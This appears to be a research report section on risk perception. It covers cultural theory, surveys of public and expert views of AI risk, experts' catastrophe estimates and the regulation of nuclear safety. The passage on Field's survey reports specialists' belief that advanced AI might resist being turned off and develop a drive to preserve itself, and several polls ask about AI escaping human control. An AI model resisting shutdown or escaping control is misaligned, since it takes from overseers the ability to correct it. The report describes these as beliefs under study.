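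### Turning the theory into a questionnaire

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first statistical tests in the early 1990s. He used surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. For example, people who agreed that the world needs a "fairness revolution" scored as more egalitarian, and those who wanted less regulation of business scored as more individualist.

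Kahan describes two problems with these scales. People often gave inconsistent answers to statements meant to measure the same worldview. The same person could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory doesn't clearly predict what such a person fears.

Kahan and his colleagues therefore used two scales. The first measures grid, from hierarchy to egalitarianism. The second measures group, from individualism to communitarianism. Each person gets a single position on each scale. In American samples, the answers within each scale are fairly consistent with one another.

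This approach has no category for fatalists. It classifies someone with high grid and weak group as a "hierarchical individualist", whom Kahan compares to a cowboy who resents the government but rules his own ranch. The statements are also very American, with several about welfare, race and women's rights, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly abroad. He argues that each society needs its own questions, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test across countries.

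Some cultural theorists object more basically that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people adopt them only while they are in those institutions. An engineer might then judge an AI risk one way at the office and another way at home, and a survey that treats worldview as a personal trait would miss this. Kahan doubts this view and suggests testing it by moving people between institutions at random to see whether their fears change, but he knew of nobody who had tried.

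### Staying in step with the group

Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs support their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because it treats a group as if it had purposes of its own. Kahan's alternative, identity-protective cognition, starts with individuals. Someone who rejects a belief their friends and allies share may lose status or friendships, so people have a usually unconscious motive to interpret evidence as their group does.

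His team tested the idea by asking about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, which most of them knew little about. Among people who received no information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Reading the same balanced arguments for and against pushed the two groups apart, to 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts.

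Participants who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, and they were also less afraid of nuclear power, genetically modified food and guns. Kahan concluded that their outlook had made them both more interested in nanotechnology and less worried about it. The same may be true of AI, so a survey showing that AI users worry less than other people wouldn't prove that using AI calms them.

In another experiment, participants judged whether the author of a book was a trustworthy expert. The author always had a doctorate from one elite university and a post at another, but the researchers varied whether he described a risk as high or low. Participants were far more likely to consider him an expert when he took the side their worldview favoured. This may be why opposing groups can each sincerely believe that most scientists agree with them.

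Kahan describes the resulting conflict as one over facts, not values. The nanotechnology experiment doesn't quite show that, because whether benefits outweigh risks depends on values as well as facts. Two people could learn the same things from the text and weigh them differently without bias. The experiment on experts is better evidence, although someone with good reasons for a belief may reasonably doubt a scientist who contradicts it.

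### How much do worldviews explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998) that worldviews have too small an effect on perceived risk to matter much. In an earlier review of mainly European studies using Dake's worldview scales, he had found that worldviews explained about 5% of the variation in perceived risk. Unreliable scales make relationships look weaker than they are, but correcting for this raised the figure only to 7%.

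If worldviews explain 5% of the variation in how much people fear a hazard, the correlation is about 0.22. Suppose a researcher used worldviews to divide people into a half predicted to be more fearful and a half predicted to be less fearful. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 57% of the first half would have above-average fear, compared with 43% of the second. Worldview would be a poor guide to any one person's fears, but a difference of 14 percentage points could still matter in an election.

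Because the European studies used a British version of the scales, Sjöberg also tried Dake's original American version on 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Worldviews explained on average 9.3% of the variation in concern about 36 social problems, but only 3.4% of the variation in ratings of 51 technological and environmental risks. They best predicted concern about problems such as poverty and racial injustice. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory is probably just wrong. A small church group cannot settle the matter, but the pattern of correlations closely matched Dake's, so the unusual sample is unlikely to fully explain the weak link between worldviews and risk ratings.

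Claire Marris and other defenders of the theory replied that the overall pattern of results fits it and that some people do think as it describes. They also emphasised the hazards for which worldviews explained the most, while Sjöberg preferred the average across hazards. Their emphasis is reasonable, because a theory about social conflict should work best on hazards that people fight over, and averaging in hazards that nobody argues about would hide this. Still, technology and the environment are the subjects the theory should explain best, and worldviews were poor predictors of people's fears about them in Fresno.

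Sjöberg's best predictor of how someone rated one risk was how they rated the others. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction, it explained 48% of the variation, and adding worldviews raised this by less than one percentage point. But saying that some people rate everything as risky hardly explains why they do. The psychometric approach also explains differences between individuals poorly, since dread accounts for so little of them. Sjöberg notes that psychometric ratings predict perceived risk better than worldviews do in direct comparisons, but also that they are much closer in meaning to perceived risk.

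Worldviews seem to influence people's fears but come nowhere near deciding them. For *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, Johnson and Swedlow (2020) gave Americans both Kahan's scales and newer versions of Dake's, and asked about their personal risk from ten hazards. Both sets of scales predicted the answers moderately well. The newer versions of Dake's explained more of the variation after accounting for demographic differences, but no measure was consistently better at predicting whether a worldview would raise or lower a particular fear. In a later review, *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis*, Johnson and Swedlow (2021) judged research on cultural theory to be fruitful but scattered.

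### Testing the theory on AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted in the spring of 2021, of 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course at Georgia Tech. The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's, as well as general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Participants then said whether they supported the use of AI, its careful management and its regulation by government, both in general and in specific uses such as medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons.

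Among the public, individualists supported using AI more, as cultural theory predicts, and people sceptical of technology supported it less. But egalitarians also supported it more, the reverse of the usual pattern. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have seen automated systems as a check on unfair hierarchies.

Another possible explanation is that some participants tend to agree with whatever they read. To make the scales more reliable, the researchers kept only statements where agreeing raised the score, so these participants would appear individualist, egalitarian and keen on AI at the same time. Removing inattentive participants made little difference to the results, which suggests that carelessness isn't the explanation but doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing.

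Support for regulation depended little on whether people expected AI to benefit them or society, and more on individualism and political orientation. Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of both using AI and having the government regulate it. People can therefore worry about a technology and still oppose regulating it, because they have separate views about government.

A model based on demographics and political orientation explained 8% of the variation in support for regulation, and adding the four values raised this to 20%. Comparing this result with Sjöberg's 5% is misleading. One of the four values was scepticism about technology, measured with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an opinion about AI. The study also measured support for policies instead of perceived risk, and it took place before ChatGPT made AI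 familiar to most people.

The students were less individualist, more egalitarian, less sceptical of technology and less averse to risk than the public. They were also 81% male. Some of the gap between specialists' and the public's views of AI may therefore reflect who chooses to study it rather than what they learn.

A more recent study drew on a survey of 5,255 American adults that the Pew Research Center ran in August 2024. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Nine questions about AI produced four groups:

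| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned, want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned about nearly everything asked |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned, often unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Least concerned, most trusting |

People in the two groups that were more worried also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues treat this as evidence for cultural theory because they think a shared worldview explains both kinds of fear.

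But the survey didn't measure worldviews, and the pattern arguably counts against the theory. Douglas and Wildavsky predicted that people would fear some dangers and dismiss others. People who worry about both AI and speeding look more like Sjöberg's participants who rated every risk as high. The differences were also small. On a three-point scale where 1 means a major problem, the Extreme Alarm group rated speeding 1.38 on average and the AI Ambivalent group rated it 1.59.

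### Gender, race and the taste for gambles

In many American surveys, white men see less risk in almost any hazard than everyone else does, a pattern researchers call the "white male effect". Kahan's team studied it in a representative sample of 1,800 Americans and found that, for environmental risks, the difference came entirely from white men with hierarchical views. Once the researchers accounted for worldviews, the race and gender gaps disappeared. Kahan proposes that these men get their status from running industry and government, so they lose the most if people come to see those activities as dangerous.

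The pattern is less consistent for AI. In Rafe and colleagues' study, men had about twice the odds women had of being in the least concerned group instead of the largest one. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the Extreme Alarm group. But Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds than white respondents of being in the least concerned group, so unusually low concern about AI is not limited to white men. Together, age, gender, race, politics and the other background characteristics only weakly predicted which group someone was in.

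In a study published in January 2026, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues looked for the causes of the gender gap. They surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works. Asked to rate on a scale up to ten whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, NDTV reported.

*Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a study that used lottery questions to measure how willing people were to gamble. Men and women who would take the gamble saw similar risks in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among people who avoided the gamble. The researchers explained the gap partly by women's greater average aversion to risk and partly by their greater exposure to disruption from AI.

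Northeastern Global News (2026) reported that women were especially sceptical when AI's economic effects were uncertain. In an experiment, researchers varied the stated probability that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As that probability fell, women's support for companies adopting AI dropped more sharply than men's.

This experiment comes closer than most surveys to separating people's attitudes to risk from their estimates of it. Men and women who saw the same probability still reacted differently, so better forecasts alone would not close the gap. However, some participants may not have believed the probability, and women with more to lose from AI could react more strongly even with the same attitude to risk. The experiment was also about jobs, and people may think differently about the chance of a catastrophe.

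The result seems to conflict with O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that people who were generally averse to risk were more supportive of AI. These researchers measured risk aversion with questions about lifestyle instead of a gamble, and their model separated it from scepticism about technology. "Risk-averse" may mean different things in the two studies.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

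Early research found signs that American conservatives worry about AI more than liberals do, the reverse of the pattern for environmental risks. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that more conservative people saw greater risk in driverless cars and in AI for medical diagnosis, although the relationship for AI in general was weak and not statistically significant. In the 2024 Pew data, the odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group were slightly higher for Republicans than for Democrats, but they were also higher for people who called themselves more liberal.

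In late 2025, Democrats and Republicans were still about equally likely to see AI as risky. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults that October how risky AI would be for society. On a five-point scale, 48.7% of Democrats, 47.0% of Republicans and 49.5% of independents chose one of the top two answers. The difference between age groups was much larger, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing one of these answers, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

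The parties differed more over what the government should do. About 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. The gap for industry funding was only four points. This fits O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' finding that attitudes to AI policy partly reflect attitudes to government.

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found the first signs of a partisan split over risk in Gallup's surveys of American workers. Democrats and Republicans had been statistically indistinguishable through 2025 in their beliefs about whether AI threatens people's jobs. By the first quarter of 2026 they were 4.2 percentage points apart, and differences in education and occupation did not explain the gap. The parties also differed in how much they used AI, with 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans using it frequently at work in early 2026, but this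 difference largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for education.

These findings are compatible, since Eom and colleagues ran their survey before the gap appeared. A small difference on one question in one quarter could easily fade, but it could also grow, because the parties can divide over an issue after years of agreeing.

Another of Kahan's experiments suggests how that might happen. His team divided 1,500 Americans into three groups to study opinions on vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. One group received no information, another read arguments for and against the vaccine, and the third read the same arguments from fictional experts with recognisable political values. Participants with opposing worldviews moved further apart when each expert took the side people would expect from someone with those values. They disagreed less when the experts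 took unexpected sides, or when both experts were equally close to a participant's own values. People worried about AI are about equally common in both American parties, so voters can't yet infer someone's party from their view of AI risk. That would change if prominent Democrats and Republicans consistently took opposite sides.

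## How do publics, researchers and developers differ over AI risk?

To measure how far the public, specialists and developers disagree about AI, researchers need to ask all of them the same questions. They have done this with the public and academic specialists, but evidence about the people who build frontier AI is thinner and comes mostly from open letters and personal statements.

### Rating the same predictions

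The most direct comparison uses the methods of the psychometric paradigm. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI specialists. The researchers wrote 71 short predictions about what AI would do or be like in ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and "value" (how positive or negative they would be overall). The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

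On average, the specialists rated the predictions as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Their average benefit rating was 15, compared with −5 for the public. The table shows the other averages and the ratings for some individual predictions, with the public's rating first in each pair.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 predictions | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −20 / −4 |
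| drives cars independently | 69 / 60 | 36 / −11 | 4 / 50 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 / 57 | 49 / 46 | −34 / 3 |
| divides society | 42 / 44 | 47 / 58 | −40 / −78 |
| knows everything about me | 44 / 35 | 61 / 74 | −47 / −63 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |

The public and the specialists largely agreed on which predictions were better or worse (their ratings of value had a correlation of 0.86). The specialists were far more comfortable with driverless cars, but they saw more risk than the public did in AI that divides society or knows everything about them. The groups disagreed most about how likely the extreme predictions were. The public thought AI was somewhat likely to escape human control, while the specialists thought it somewhat unlikely.

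Both groups rated AI that knows everything about them as riskier than AI that destroys humanity, so they can't have been rating only how bad each outcome would be. They may have mixed severity with likelihood, or just reacted to the wording. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief prompts capture quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

### How much risk counts against benefit

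Brauner and colleagues also asked how people combine risk and benefit into an overall verdict. They averaged each person's ratings and used regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best predicts one measure from others. The equations were:

- Public: value = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk
- Specialists: value = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the public's equation predicts that this person's overall verdict will be 3.6 points lower. For two specialists, the predicted difference is only 2 points. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public (the ratio of benefit weight to risk weight was 1.95) and about three times as much for the specialists (3.19).

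In this study, specialists judged AI more favourably on average because they saw less risk and more benefit in it. Their equation also gives risk less weight, which looks like evidence that they tolerate more risk for a given benefit. But that does not explain their better average verdict, because their equation also starts from a lower constant and the two differences cancel out. Putting the public's average ratings into the specialists' equation gives −20, which is the public's own average verdict.

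The weights are also a poor measure of risk attitude, which is how people treat bad outcomes when they agree on the probabilities. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among specialists (−0.30). The affect heuristic predicts this pattern. If one general feeling about AI produces all of a person's ratings, we can learn little from the equation about how that person would trade risk for benefit.

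The weights also depend on the method. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) analysed only the German public and compared the 71 predictions rather than people. In that analysis, benefit counted only about 1.4 times as much as risk. The figure for specialists is also imprecise because there were so few of them. The margin of error on their risk weight alone would allow a benefit-to-risk ratio from about 2 to 8.

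The specialists were a convenience sample. The researchers wrote to about 450 people from their own networks and recent publications and conferences, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 77 were from Germany, 93 were men, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Few are likely to have worked on frontier models. The public sample was older, with a median age of 51 compared with 36.5 for the specialists, so age and gender may account for some of the gap.

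### American adults and AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a larger American comparison, found an even wider gap. It reports surveys that the Pew Research Center conducted in 2024 of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences on subjects including business, policy, ethics and engineering.

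| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
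| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

The public and the experts differed most over AI's benefits. They were about equally worried about false information and bias, and majorities of both feared that the government would regulate AI too little. But three-quarters of the experts expected to gain from AI personally, compared with only a quarter of the public. Someone who expects no benefit has little reason to accept risk, so the public could be less enthusiastic about AI and tolerate less risk from it even if both groups estimated every harm identically.

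The experts were not always more optimistic than the public. For example, 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. As with the toxicologists, the experts' views also depended partly on who employed them. Of those who worked at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked in business.

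Pew could not weight the expert answers to match the whole profession because nobody knows exactly who belongs to it, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Both surveys took place in 2024, before the models of 2026 existed.

### How wording changes the polls

More recent polls cover only the public. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the latest answers to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, as did Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be negative or positive.

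| Poll in 2026 | Negative | Equal or mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and about half did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option, and its share of negative answers was 14 points higher than Gallup's, while its share of positive answers was 25 points higher. Many people with mixed feelings apparently choose the positive answer when they have to pick a side. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society.

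Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that negative answers about AI outnumbered positive ones in all five polls, each based on a random sample of the population. The margin is much less certain. Negative answers were almost six times as common as positive ones in Pew's poll but only about one and a half times as common in Quinnipiac's.

Wording also affects the trend. The share of people giving Gallup's negative answer rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while concern on Pew's question rose only from 50% to 52%. Pew's big increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and its figure has hardly moved since.

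Polls about the speed of development are more useful for studying tolerance. In late September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most people, then, do not demand that AI be risk-free.

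Quinnipiac also found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This wording is better than asking only whether safety matters, because it mentions a drawback. But the drawback is vague, and some supporters might object if slower development delayed a medical treatment or cost them money.

The partisan gap may be widening. In June, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In the later AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Some of the difference may again come from the wording. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, so the AP-NORC question was partly about his policy.

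Opinion about AI companies is much more one-sided than opinion about AI itself. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found that only 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not and 46% did not know enough to say. Some of the support for slowing down may therefore come from distrust of the people in charge, and better safety tests alone would not remove that support.

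Using AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. However, YouGov found that people who had never used AI were more likely to expect bad effects on society. Regular users may expect more good from AI than non-users do and still worry about it just as much.

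### What specialists say about catastrophe

Polls about catastrophe usually measure the public's concern, while surveys of specialists often collect probability estimates. In September 2026, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could reasonably be very concerned, so these answers do not show that the public thinks it is likely.

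The best-known estimates from researchers date from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among those who answered, the median estimate was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

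Specialists' answers also depend on the wording. Some of the researchers answered a narrower question about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by humans being unable to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that the estimates are rough.

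In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about a shorter period and a much wider range of harms (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants considered 24 types of risk, including fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, but gave detailed ratings only for those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

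If companies and governments took no further precautions, the specialists on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. Adding these figures together would be misleading, because one disaster could count under several risks.

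They also do not mean that specialists became much more pessimistic after 2023, because the definition of catastrophe was much broader. It included more than a million deaths (about 0.01% of the world's population), but also losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to things like democracy or privacy. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, while US government agencies generally use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms within each level may not be equivalent. Grouping them can bring a value judgement into what looks like a pure risk estimate.

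The participants may also have been more worried than other specialists. They were experts on AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and they rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

The specialists in the study also rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every AI risk, but as only minimally or moderately responsible for reducing most of them. They assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They thought these developers were moderately to highly vulnerable too, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage.

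### Why specialists disagree with one another

Specialists' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", range from almost zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, mostly academics, to find out why. Their answers tended to fall into two groups of related beliefs. Some participants saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the dangers are exaggerated. Other participants saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

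| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These disagreements among specialists are largely about facts. Experiments on more capable models could provide evidence about whether an advanced system would resist being turned off, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Two specialists with the same risk tolerance could therefore disagree about whether to build such a system.

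The disagreement is also less complete than a split into two groups implies. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve serious work.

Participants who were less worried also tended to know less about safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that teaching these ideas would help the discussion. But the survey cannot show that learning about them makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Kahan raised the same problem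 about people who knew about nanotechnology and liked it.

The sample was small, with only 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. About one in ten people who received the survey answered it. The survey is good evidence that these clusters of belief exist, but not of how common they are.

### Developers who fear a catastrophe

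In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that by October the leaders of companies developing frontier AI were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

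Some people at these companies have estimated the risk. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. These are personal judgements about different outcomes, so averaging them would not give a meaningful figure.

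They also come from people who chose to speak publicly, and the letter's signatories chose to sign. In Field's survey, industry participants were more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Many engineers at AI companies may think the danger is small. A proper anonymous survey of staff at frontier companies, with questions matching those put to the public, would be very useful.

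Even a few such statements make the AI dispute very different from the one over nuclear power in the 1970s. Official estimates of nuclear power's danger were far lower than many lay people's, so supporters could argue that opponents overestimated it. With AI, some of the people building the technology give estimates that would alarm almost anyone. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is the estimate given by person B, who opposed the release in the earlier example.

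Some developers may tolerate more risk than other people because they expect much larger benefits, such as cures for major diseases. Someone who thinks AI could save hundreds of millions of lives might accept a chance of disaster that someone who expects only better office software would find unacceptable. Developers also stand to gain money, status and interesting work.

People with an ordinary tolerance for risk might still choose to develop AI because of what they believe about rivals. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 9% if their company continues and 10% if it stops, because a less careful company would take its place. A critic might agree about the 10% but think the chance rises to 11% if the company continues, because that adds a competitor to the race. They would disagree about what the company should do, but if each assumed it would stop, both would answer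 10% to a survey that asked only for the overall chance of catastrophe.

The calls for a coordinated slowdown suggest that beliefs about rivals do matter. People who were comfortable with a 10% risk would have little reason to ask governments to slow everyone down. But while the US president opposes a slowdown, a developer can call for one without giving anything up, and rules that bind everyone can protect the companies already in the lead. The calls are therefore weak evidence of what the companies would accept if a slowdown required sacrifices from them.

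Either way, correcting the public's estimates would not settle the dispute. A member of the public could accept Hubinger's estimate and still conclude that companies should stop, because the public gets less of the benefit and did not choose to join the race. Like C in the earlier example, that person would be disagreeing about how much risk to tolerate.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

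Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how worried people were about different risks.

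Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones. Polls likewise show the public worrying about jobs, false information and human survival at the same time. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

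The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of one danger means less of another. They are weaker evidence about politics, where time and money are limited. A legislature that spends a year on a law on extinction risk may have no time left for one on biased hiring software, even if voters care about both.

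## What did nuclear power show about safety targets and public consent?

Lay people ranked nuclear power among the most frightening technologies while many specialists thought its risks were small. Regulators had to decide which reactors could run despite this disagreement. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, American and British officials turned the vague idea of acceptable risk into yearly probabilities.

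The first American regulators had no such numbers. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but nobody could yet calculate that probability. Engineers instead assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and designed each reactor to withstand them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation in the mid-1970s. Its own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, dates the first method for calculating the safety of the standard American reactor to the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

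Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. To estimate how often a system would fail, they worked backwards through the broken parts and human mistakes that could disable it. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of each outcome.

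Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the building that should contain the radiation fails one time in 10. The chance of a release is then 1 in a million per year. But this assumes the failures are independent. If whatever disables the cooling always disables the containment too, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000 per year.

The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. The official review supported the study's method but found that the study had understated its uncertainty and that the summary described the work poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

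The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so the accident supported its method but discredited its reassuring summary.

Estimates of accident risk could also change greatly when analysts recalculated them. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the industry, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely.

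### The American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry told the agency to explain how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts, drafted trial goals in 1980. Industry bodies also made proposals. One came from Chauncey Starr, the engineer who had tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records and by then worked at the electricity industry's research institute.

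| Proposal or policy | Limit on yearly risk of death per person |
|---|---|
| Starr, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Starr, design target | 1 in 100 million |
| Atomic Industrial Forum (a trade body) | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC in 1986, immediate death | About 1 in 2 million |
| NRC in 1986, death from cancer | About 1 in 500,000 |

The NRC set its limits as fractions of other risks. For someone living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of immediate death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The probabilities in the table are these fractions of American death rates at the time, when accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 people a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000.

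The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it added that a larger share would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters preferred 1%. Choosing between the two meant judging how much extra risk neighbours should bear.

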